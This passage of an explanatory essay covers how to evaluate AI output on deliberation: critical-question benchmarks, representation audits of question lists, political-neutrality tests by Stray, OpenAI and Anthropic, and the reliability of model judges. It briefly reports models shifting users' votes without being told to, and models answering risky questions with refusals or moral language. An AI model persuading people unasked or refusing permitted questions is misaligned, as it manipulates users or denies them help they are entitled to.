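### Questions meant to challenge an argument

Neutrality is the wrong standard for some questions. If a landlord tells the meeting that tenants always ruin carpets, a good question would be how many tenants he has had. This puts pressure on him, but Alexy's rules allow anyone to ask it. The evaluator should instead check whether the question addresses his argument.

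*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents a test for judging AI-generated questions, built from 220 passages of real debate and about 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers called a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it couldn't. A question could be invalid because it rested on faulty reasoning or was general enough to fit any text. In some models' output, half of the questions followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker gives for a claim.

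A question also counted as invalid if it introduced a concept missing from the passage. This rule keeps the test focused on the speaker's argument, but it conflicts with the right to introduce new assertions. For example, a tenant would get no credit for asking whether the landlord had ever explained the inventory in her language.

The annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.54. But when Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to apply the same labels, the models' agreement with people was never above 0.1, barely better than chance. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but an evaluator who plans to use a model judge for this task should compare it with human labels first.

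The benchmark was also the basis for a 2025 competition among 13 teams. The winners, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), describe their approach in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. They used one model to write critical questions and another to select the best three. In their experiments with small models, Llama 3.1 wrote eight candidates, four with the help of a catalogue of common argument types and four without, and Gemma 2 selected from them.

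| Who selects three of the eight questions | Share of selected questions that are useful |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 59.3% |
| A perfect selector | 93.5% |

The first model nearly always wrote enough good questions, but the second often failed to pick them out. Its selections were only 3.4 points better than random choice, out of a possible 37.6. Favero and colleagues had also told the second model that if several candidates were similar, the point they raised must be important. That may help it find an argument's most obvious weakness, but a model repeating a question doesn't show that people care about it.

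The two highest-ranking teams in the competition used proprietary models, according to the *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (2025). Favero and colleagues used GPT-4o in two of their three entries. An automatic system first scored the questions by matching them to similar ones that people had already labelled. None of the three entries scored above 50 percent, and between 28 and 36 percent of their questions got no credit because they had no close match. After people marked the questions by hand, the winning score was 67.6 percent.

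Models may also favour certain kinds of challenge. In *Assessing Cognitive Alignment between Large Language Models and Humans* (March 2026), Pothong, Reisert and colleagues compared questions from experts and two GPT models about 20 short arguments. About 30 percent of the models' questions were about vague terms, compared with 18 percent of the experts' questions. The paper also reports that the models neglected other people's perspectives, but 13 percent of their questions were about these, compared with 15 percent of the experts', a difference of only a few questions. If models do favour questions about vague terms, an evaluator would have to look at the whole list to detect it, because each question may be reasonable on its own.

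### When a list represents people

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) developed a way to audit lists of questions. They studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and proposes questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only 5 to 15 questions, so a moderator has to leave out most of those proposed.

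Their audit is based on justified representation, which requires that every large enough group with a shared preference gets at least one item on a short list. If the list has k places for n people, a group is large enough when it has at least n/k members. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the same requirement to online comments, where a group has a shared preference if all its members approve of at least one of the same comments.

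De and colleagues use scores instead of simple approval. Let u_i(q) be how much person i values question q, and let v_i(W) be the score that person i gives their favourite question on the list W. The list fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people and an omitted question q for which

the lowest u_i(q) in S > the highest v_i(W) in S.

To measure how well a list does, they find the largest group that satisfies this inequality for any omitted question. If that group has c members, the list's score is

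α = c × k/n.

A lower score is better. A score of 1 or more means that a group large enough to deserve a place didn't get one.

Suppose six residents each submit a question, and the expert panel has time for two. A group then needs 6/2 = 3 members to deserve one of the two places. The list of chosen questions contains Dev's about disputing a deduction and Finn's about what landlords may deduct. It omits Ana's question about how to prove what a carpet looked like when a tenant moved in.

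| Resident | Score for Dev's question | Score for Finn's question | Best score on the list | Score for Ana's omitted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chidi | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dev | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Eve | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Finn | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Ana, Ben and Chidi all prefer the omitted question to every question on the list. Their lowest score for it is 0.7, and their highest score for any listed question is 0.4. There are three of them, so α = 3 × 2/6 = 1 and the list fails.

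If Chidi were happy with Dev's question and scored it 0.9, only Ana and Ben would object. Then α would be 2 × 2/6 = 0.67, and the list would pass even though a third of the residents wanted something else.

The list would also pass if Chidi scored Ana's question 0.35 instead of 0.7. He would still like it slightly better than the two listed questions, but 0.35 is below Ben's 0.4, so the three would no longer satisfy the inequality together. The requirement protects groups with a strong shared preference, so three people with a mild one may get nothing.

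### How the audit works

The audit has to find the largest dissatisfied group without checking every possible group, which would take far too long with hundreds of people. De and colleagues' simplest method has four steps:

1. Record each person's best score for any question on the list.
2. Take one of the questions that people submitted, and use each of the recorded scores in turn as a threshold.
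3. At each threshold, count the people who score the submitted question above it and whose best score on the list is no higher than it.
4. Repeat this for every submitted question, take the largest count, and multiply it by k/n.

In the example, a threshold of 0.4 gives the group of three. With 293 people and 293 questions, the method takes about 25 million comparisons, which is easy for a computer. A faster version sorts people by their scores first.

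Participants in a real deliberation don't have time to score hundreds of questions, so De and colleagues estimate each person's scores from the question that person submitted. A language model turns every question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A person's estimated score for a question is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of their own question, which is close to 1 when the two are nearly the same.

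### Moderators, optimized lists and AI-written lists

De and colleagues audited 12 past panels on American electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. They compared the moderators' lists of questions with random ones and with the best possible selection of participants' own questions, found with an optimization program. They also had GPT-4o write 100 lists of new questions for each panel to summarize what participants had asked.

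| Source of the list | Range of α across panels | Panels where α was 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Moderator | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (average) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.28–0.58 | 0 of 12 |
| Optimization program | 0.24–0.53 | 0 of 12 |

The moderators' lists failed in half of the 12 panels. In the worst case, a group more than twice the size needed to earn a place on the list got none. The average AI-written list scored better than the moderator's in 10 panels, although the difference was negligible in two of them.

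The best AI-written list beat the optimization program in three panels, tied in three and lost in six, including the four largest, which had 164 to 293 questions. A model can sometimes do better than any selection of existing questions because one new question can combine several people's concerns. That advantage seems to disappear when there are more questions to summarize.

The comparison somewhat favours the computers, because De and colleagues chose the optimized list and the best AI-written list using the same score they then used to judge them. The moderators didn't know about this score and may have had other aims, such as choosing questions the experts could answer. The average AI-written list is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show how much the 100 lists differ, so an organizer who plans to use the first list a model writes should audit it.

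A list with good coverage can still fail the checks on wording. For one panel on electoral reform, the best AI-written list and the optimized list tied at 0.42. The AI-written list included "Which electoral reforms could most effectively reduce gerrymandering and partisanship?" Someone who thinks none of the reforms would reduce gerrymandering or partisanship has to dispute the premise before the experts can answer. The optimized list included a participant's question about how to "benefit all Americans," which is too vague to get a useful reply. An evaluator would need to correct the wording of both lists and rerun the audit, since new wording changes the scores.

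### Similar wording and shared concerns

The results depend on whether similarity between questions shows what people care about. De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as duplicates or not. In about 87 percent of cases, a randomly chosen duplicate pair got a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair of different questions. This is good evidence that the method can recognize two versions of the same question, but much weaker evidence that a person would be content to hear someone else's question answered instead of their own.

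Questions with similar wording can also express opposing concerns, and the same problem can arise when software matches critiques to a group statement. "How can we stop landlords from abusing deposits?" and "How can we stop tenants from abusing deposits?" differ by one word, so the audit might treat a landlord as satisfied when the panel discusses only the tenant's question.

The opposite mistake can happen when people express the same concern in different words. The tenant who wrote "Carpet old. Not fair I pay" might be satisfied with a question about how depreciation affects deductions, but the two texts share little wording. In the competition for critical questions, matching by similarity also missed many questions that people then judged useful.

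The choice of embedding model also matters. De and colleagues optimized lists with one model and audited them with another, and every list still passed. But in one panel, a list's score rose from 0.29 to 0.86 when they switched models. An evaluator should use at least two embedding models and be cautious about small differences between lists' scores.

De and colleagues used similarity because organizers usually know little about participants, and because a moderator can easily explain that a listed question resembles the one someone submitted. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't ask the original participants whether the estimates were right, and suggest doing so at future events. The council could ask each resident to score ten of the submitted questions from 0 to 10, including some on the draft list, and compare these ratings with the similarity scores.

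Even accurate ratings would leave out some people. The optimization program treats each submitted question as one voter, whether it came from one person or a small group that agreed on it. Someone who submitted two questions counts twice, and someone too shy to submit one doesn't count at all.

### What proportional coverage leaves out

Justified representation protects minorities more than a simple vote does. If 100 people at a meeting vote on a list of ten questions, all ten could be questions that the same 60 people like. Justified representation guarantees a place on the list to any ten people with a strong enough shared preference.

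However, the requirement does little to constrain the remaining places. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a seven-place list in which two very popular opinions might satisfy the requirement and leave the other five places unconstrained. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each item to represent about the same number of people, but a list can meet that standard and still contain items that largely repeat each other.

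Neither version gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls does. Suppose Eve is the only resident who asks what a tenant can do if she needs her deposit back to avoid becoming homeless. One resident in six is too small a group to be entitled to one of two places, so the council can leave her question out. Someone behind the veil who cared most about the worst outcome would probably include it, because Eve has more to lose than a resident who is curious about how deductions work. The audit can't take this into account, because similarity between questions doesn't measure how much is at stake.

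Proportional coverage also differs from Habermas's right to raise any topic, which doesn't depend on how many people share a concern. The audit compares a list only with the questions people submitted. If the council collected questions only in English, the list could get an excellent score even though some residents had no chance to contribute.

An expert panel can't answer 293 questions in an evening, so the council needs a rule for sharing the time, and proportionality is a reasonable one. The council could reserve one place for a question that too few people share to earn a place under that rule, and choose it by how much is at stake for them. It could also publish the draft list in several languages and accept objections before the meeting. A tenant who sees no question about proving the condition of a carpet could then ask for one, even without two other people who want it.

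## Judging neutrality on disputed political questions

After the council's meeting, a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rent increases. The law can't settle this question the way it may settle who pays for a worn carpet, and people who know all the facts still disagree. Many people want a chatbot to be neutral on such questions. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a good approximation.

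In an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several language models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues against pursuing neutrality by training models to have no such effect, because they would have to hide any fact or argument that might change someone's mind. For Stray, it matters why people changed their minds, because they may have heard a better argument or the model may have left out something important.

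### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes surveying each side of a dispute about whether an answer fairly includes its view, given that the answer may include other views too. The best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides reach at once, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. The idea resembles Wikipedia's policy that all the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they agree on nothing else.

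Suppose the evaluator surveys supporters and opponents of a rent cap about two answers.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Approval that both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the case for a cap | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The case for each side | 58% | 55% | 56.5% | 55% |

The second answer wins, although its average is lower, because the evaluator considers only the side that likes each answer least. This is maximin applied to sides instead of persons.

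The worst-off side is the side that likes the answer least, so its members may be rich, unlike Rawls's least advantaged people. The sides also count equally, whatever their size. If 70 percent of residents support the cap, 68 percent of all residents approve of the first answer (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40), and only 57 percent approve of the second.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure more exactly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The evaluator discards an answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The evaluator can then choose the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, or the one whose lower approval score is highest, which is the maximin rule. If the evaluator could test every possible variation of the text, both rules would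 normally select the same answer, at the point on the frontier where s₁ = s₂.

With only a few answers to choose from, the two rules can select different ones. Suppose one answer gets 65 percent from supporters and 55 percent from opponents, and another gets 53 and 56. Maximin selects the first, but the second has the smaller gap. Choosing the second would lower the supporters' figure by 12 points and raise the opponents' by one. Rawls's parties don't envy each other, so they would have no reason to accept this loss for the sake of equality. Stray and colleagues used the smallest gap for their main results, but found that the choice of rule made little difference to which answers won.

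They also argue that equal approval satisfies the veil of ignorance because it treats the sides symmetrically, but the veil can apply only to the choice of the rule, since the people who rate the answers know which side they are on. Someone who chose the rule without knowing their side would want protection against a one-sided answer, but might still prefer the higher average approval, for the reasons Harsanyi gave.

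### What people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested their definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted. They generated eight answers to each question. Five models each gave their default answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each favored one side, and the third was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

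Each participant stated a position on each of four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. A rating of 0 meant strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response," and 1 meant strong agreement.

| Answer | Average rating, conservative side | Average rating, liberal side | Issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
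| GPT-5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

These are average ratings, not percentages of people, so 0.68 is slightly below "agree" (0.75). Both sides liked the balanced answer nearly as much as one that argued only their own case. But on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer included the other side. Some readers also rejected the idea of balance, including one who wrote that there were not two sides to consider on school vouchers.

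Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. This fits an earlier study, described by Harrison (2025), in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Grok's default answers pleased both sides almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more and the other at least as much. An evaluator who measured only the gap between the two sides would have ranked Grok's answers alongside the balanced ones.

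Participants also rated each answer's fairness. Their ratings fell by at most 2 percent on average when they saw a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. People seem to find an answer that agrees with them about as fair as one that covers both sides, so an evaluator has to ask people on the other side too.

The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer got about 186 ratings per issue, split between the two sides, so a gap of a few points on one issue could easily be due to chance.

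### The developers' own tests

The companies that build the models mostly use model judges, which are cheaper than surveys. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the user asks in the neutral version what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, complains of "racist border militarization" in the charged liberal version, and claims that the country is "being invaded" in the charged conservative one.

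GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

1. dismissing the user's political view
2. amplifying the slant of the question
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side when several viewpoints are legitimate
5. refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, where lower is better, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. Stray and colleagues likewise found that people approved less of answers to charged questions.

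OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI's researchers said the public probably perceives more bias than they found, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

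Anthropic published its test a month later, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI," as Fortune (2025) reported. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consists of two requests for the same kind of help, one for each political side, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans'. The method resembles the identity swap test, except that the evaluator swaps the political position. It needs the same control for noise.

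Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. The test also recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46 percent of its replies. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent.

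The ranking partly reflects differences in the models' instructions. The Claude models ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own chatbot, which tell them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that instructions can noticeably affect the scores.

The choice of judge had a smaller effect. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the pairs. If each judge passed 90 percent of the pairs, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.56. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges disagreed partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

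Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are so close to the previous year's scores that the test may have little room left to show improvement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the company's 2025 test but gives no new scores.

The results of Anthropic's test and the survey by Stray and colleagues partly agree. GPT and Llama did worst on Anthropic's test, and their default answers had the largest gaps in the survey. This is weak evidence that model judges detect what people notice, because the comparison covers only five companies and mostly different versions of their models.

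Claude's constitution sets a higher standard than either method can measure. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy" by people of all political views. A survey can show that people see Claude as fair, but it can't show that they are right.

### Public reason

Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* (1993) suggests one way to decide when such trust is justified. Rawls assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and what makes a good life. When they decide constitutional matters or questions of basic justice, they use political power over one another, so he thought they owe each other reasons that all reasonable citizens, as free and equal people, could accept. He called this standard public reason.

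Public reason allows appeals to shared political values such as equal liberty and fair opportunity, to ordinary evidence, and to undisputed scientific findings. A reason that depends on one group's scripture is not enough by itself. Rawls later accepted that people may offer religious reasons in political debate, as long as they also give sufficient public reasons in due course.

The word "reasonable" excludes some views. For Rawls, reasonable citizens propose fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and do not use the state to suppress other reasonable people's beliefs. Suppose 30 percent of residents want the city to reserve its cheapest flats for Christians. Under maximum equal approval, they could count as a side, and the winning answer would have to satisfy them about as well as it satisfies everyone else. Under public reason, their disapproval would not count against an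 answer, because Muslim residents could not reasonably accept the policy as equal citizens.

Stray defends including people like this by distinguishing them from their ideas. Treating the sides equally implies that the people on each side have equal dignity, not that their opinions are equally good. Stray also draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democratic politics has to include groups with incompatible goals because those it shuts out may turn against democracy. Stray and colleagues would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

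Rawls could agree with much of this. He would protect these residents' right to speak and vote, and public reason does not require a chatbot to conceal what they think. Rawls applied public reason to judges, officials, legislators and candidates, and to citizens when they vote on fundamental questions, but not to discussions in churches or universities. A chatbot that explains to a resident what people think about housing is not exercising political power. But if the council uses the same model to draft its official justification for a policy on who may live in its flats, public reason does apply.

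To check such a draft, two readers could list its reasons and note what a person would have to believe to accept each one. For example, anyone can check the claim that half of the city's tenants spend more than 40 percent of their income on rent, but only some residents could accept the claim that God wants the city to favour Christians. The readers will sometimes disagree about which beliefs are reasonable, and they should report those cases instead of hiding them in a total score.

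### Approval before discussion

Stray and colleagues also claim that balancing approval fulfils Habermas's idea of participation on an equal footing. Their survey counts both sides equally, but the participants read and rated the answers alone, so no one could question an answer or hear why someone on the other side disliked it.

For Habermas, approval counts only after people have heard each other's objections. A supporter of the rent cap might approve of the second answer at first, then change her mind when another resident points out that it leaves out people still looking for a flat. The evaluator could let the two sides question each other and then measure approval again, as with the Habermas Machine's statements.

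The developers' tests are even further from a discussion. Anthropic's test judges a single reply to a single prompt, which could penalize a model that starts with a general answer and gets more specific as the user asks questions. Cen, who worked on a study of chatbots' election-related responses, favours this gradual approach. She told Fortune (2025) that it could allow more understanding and nuance than a personalized answer given all at once.

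Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* introduces DeliberationBench, which is closer to Habermas's view. The benchmark compares how an AI system changes people's opinions with how a deliberative poll changes them. Its makers accept that a model may change people's minds, but want it to do so in much the way a good discussion would. Even a perfect match would not show that the user had considered the same arguments as the people in the poll.

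### Who decides what the sides are

The choice of sides can determine which answer wins. Suppose that many residents who oppose the rent cap want the city to build public housing instead. Only 30 percent of them approve of the answer that gives the case for and against a cap, because it never mentions building. A longer answer that covers all three positions gets 52, 50 and 48 percent approval from the three sides. This longer answer wins only if the evaluator counts the residents who want public housing as a separate side.

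Stray and colleagues defined the sides separately for each issue, using questions from established opinion surveys, instead of dividing everyone into liberals and conservatives. Every question still had exactly two sides. Their data support defining the sides by issue, since people's views on labour unions and the death penalty, for instance, had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide.

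For future work, they suggest justified representation, the requirement De and colleagues used to audit lists of questions. If an answer has room for three positions, any group that makes up at least a third of the population and largely agrees would get one of them. This is less arbitrary than letting a company choose the sides, but it can leave out a good objection that few people share, as it can with lists of questions.

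The measure also gives each side an incentive to be hard to please. Suppose a third answer, mostly the case against a cap, has the approval of 42 percent of supporters and 78 percent of opponents. The answer that presents both cases beats it, 55 to 42. If a campaign then persuades opponents to reject any answer that includes the other side, and their approval of the two-sided answer drops to 41 percent, the one-sided answer wins, 42 to 41. Such a campaign would be harder to organize in a survey of randomly chosen people than in an open online vote.

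Another objection, made by the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others, is that equal treatment can preserve an unequal society. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often a minority, and that their measure gives minorities more influence than numbers alone would. They also want all sides to keep using the same source of information, and point out that people disagree about who has the power. The reply about minorities does not fit every dispute. Landlords are a minority in most cities, so a measure that gives extra weight to opponents of a rent cap may help the side that already has more money.

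### False balance

Critics of neutrality have long complained that it can make a baseless claim look as credible as a well-supported one. Starting in 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes the risk that such rules create false equivalence and give fringe views equal airtime.

Maximum equal approval can also reward leaving out a fact. Suppose rents in the city rose by 6 percent last year, but many supporters of the cap believe they doubled. An answer that includes the true figure gets 45 percent approval from supporters and 60 percent from opponents. Without the figure, it gets 58 percent from supporters and 55 percent from opponents, so the less informative version scores higher.

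Stray and colleagues reply that they designed their test for questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They concede that most real controversies involve both. They also expect people to object when the other side's case is misleading, which should push answers towards accuracy, but they have not yet tested this. Objections from opponents of the cap would probably work against an answer claiming that rents had doubled. Objections would not correct a mistake that both sides believe, and in the example they fail because supporters dislike the true figure more than opponents mind its omission.

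Stray discusses whether a model should give both sides when someone asks about the shape of the earth. Most users would find the case for a flat earth tiresome. But a user who believes the earth is flat should get the best arguments for that view alongside the arguments against it, in the hope that the better case will persuade them. This is close to what Habermas wanted, because the user gets reasons instead of a dismissal. Public reason would still prevent a government from basing a policy on the belief that the earth is flat.

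Factual questions are also a problem for the developers' tests. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and the judge checks whether both replies offer similarly strong evidence. If only one position has good research behind it, a model that accurately reports this could lose points. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by counting one-sided coverage as bias only when several viewpoints are legitimate, but someone has to decide when they are. Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to present multiple perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus."

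A practical solution is to check the facts first and compare approval only among accurate answers. Accuracy needs a separate test because a model can treat both sides alike and still get facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 study by Forum AI, nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

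### Answers that offend nobody

A model could also try to win approval by saying very little. An answer such as "Rent caps are a complex issue, and there are good arguments on both sides" would offend few people but teach readers nothing. Many people believe the Fairness Doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics so they could stay out of trouble. Language models can do something similar. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) gave eight now-outdated models 526 controversial questions from Reddit. The models tended to respond to the riskiest questions with refusals or moral language.

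Defenders of maximum equal approval can reply that it requires approval to be high as well as equal, and that people who want to see a good case for their own view will not give a high rating to an answer without one. The survey partly supports this. The balanced answers contained arguments for both sides, and only 4 percent of their ratings were very low, compared with 7 percent for default answers and 14 percent for one-sided ones. But Stray and colleagues did not include a deliberately empty answer, so the survey doesn't show how people would have rated one.

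They also measured whether people approved of an answer, not whether they learned from it. Some did learn. After reading Gemini's answer about the minimum wage, one participant wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." An evaluator could test this by asking people, before and after they read an answer, to give one good argument for the side they oppose. If the share who can do so rises from 35 to 60 percent after the answer that gives both cases, but only to 37 percent after the empty one, the empty answer has failed even if more people approve of it.

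## Finding out whether a passing score means what the theory means

A chatbot's answer can win approval from both sides of a dispute without teaching anyone anything. On any check, a text can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with Rawls's or Habermas's theory, so validating a check means collecting evidence about what its scores measure.

### How to validate a check

One check counts how often a chatbot answers a tenant's challenge with a reason. To test this check, the evaluator can start by having two readers score the same 50 transcripts separately and correcting their agreement for chance. If they often disagree, the score depends on who reads the transcript. If they agree, the instructions are clear, but the check may still be a bad one, because both readers could count "because that is the law" as a reason every time.

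The evaluator should also compare the scores with an independent measure. A housing lawyer who hasn't seen the scores could read each conversation and judge whether the tenant ended up with a reason she could act on. If the lawyer mostly approves of the conversations that scored well, the check is probably detecting something real. Participants' impressions are a weaker measure. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that people who preferred language models as facilitators of group discussions mainly cited inclusivity, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

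The evaluator can also test whether the score separates cases already known to differ. For example, the evaluator could copy the 50 transcripts and replace every reason with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and tone, such as "Carpets come in many materials, and each has its own history." If the originals average 82 percent and the damaged copies 79, the check mostly measures whether a reply sounds like an explanation. If the copies average 15, the check is detecting whether the reasons are relevant. Real cases can serve the same purpose. Bächtiger and Lindell use a best-practice discussion as a benchmark for judging others.

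### What agreement between model judges shows

Few evaluators can pay people to read thousands of transcripts. Many use several model judges instead and treat agreement between them as a sign that the scores are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) by having five model judges and three human raters score 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, money and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between two scorers, where 1 is a perfect match.

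| What they scored | Two people | Two model judges | A model judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer makes things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer does what the task requires | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the model judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58 and 66 percent of the level of agreement among people, compared with 88 percent on the last criterion, where a rater can check the answer against stated requirements. The judges seem to share a standard that people don't, and adding more judges doesn't help, because averaging removes only the differences between them. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4, are now old, so an evaluator should measure the gap again for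 newer ones.

An evaluator who has to rely on model judges should ask them as many questions with checkable answers as possible. It is fairly easy to check whether a reply names a rule that the tenant can look up, but judging whether the reply is respectful is subjective.

Model judges may share a bias toward polish. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, describe a pitch deck for a company that planned to sell after-school tutoring in China. Model judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections, but none of them pointed out that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

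The pitch deck comes from a study in which three model judges scored 32 models' writing on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.72, because averaging over 100 texts hides many disagreements. A judge that reliably identifies the better of two models may therefore be a poor guide to whether a single reply to a tenant is fair. Some of the agreement also came from the scoring sheet. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the correlation fell to about 0.24, and giving the judges the same headings with nothing under them restored 62 percent of the total agreement.

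Song and colleagues then had the judges write down relevant knowledge before scoring. Agreement fell, which they take as evidence that the earlier consensus was superficial. Claude lowered its score for the pitch deck from 9.3 to 6.5 once its notes included the ban, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. But the judges were also writing their own criteria, which by itself lowers agreement, so the fall in agreement doesn't show that the new scores were better. Only a comparison with human experts could show that.

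Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked 4,500 people to rate summaries of public opinion and trained a small model on their ratings. The small model's ratings matched people's ratings better than those from a wide range of general-purpose models used as judges.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

*The Deliberative Deficit* compares a score for discussion quality with an independent measure of what the discussion achieved. Flechtner uses 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, each a language model playing one participant. The topics came from 12 real citizens' assemblies, where randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy. Every agent took the same survey twice. In 660 runs nothing happened between the surveys, and in the other 1,320 the agents discussed the topic for two rounds. Half of these discussions began with a simple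 instruction to deliberate, and half with a longer one that asked for respect, reasons and attention to the common good.

Flechtner scored the discussions with AQuA, the automated measure designed for online comments. To measure their effect, he used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which shows whether people who share reasons to a given degree also share policy preferences to that degree. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the topic, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants i and j, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) is the correlation between their policy rankings. With n_p pairs in the group,

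DRI = 1 − (2/n_p) × the sum of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)| over all pairs.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi rate statements about worn carpets and rank five possible rules.

| Pair | Correlation of considerations | Correlation of preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chidi | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Chidi | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

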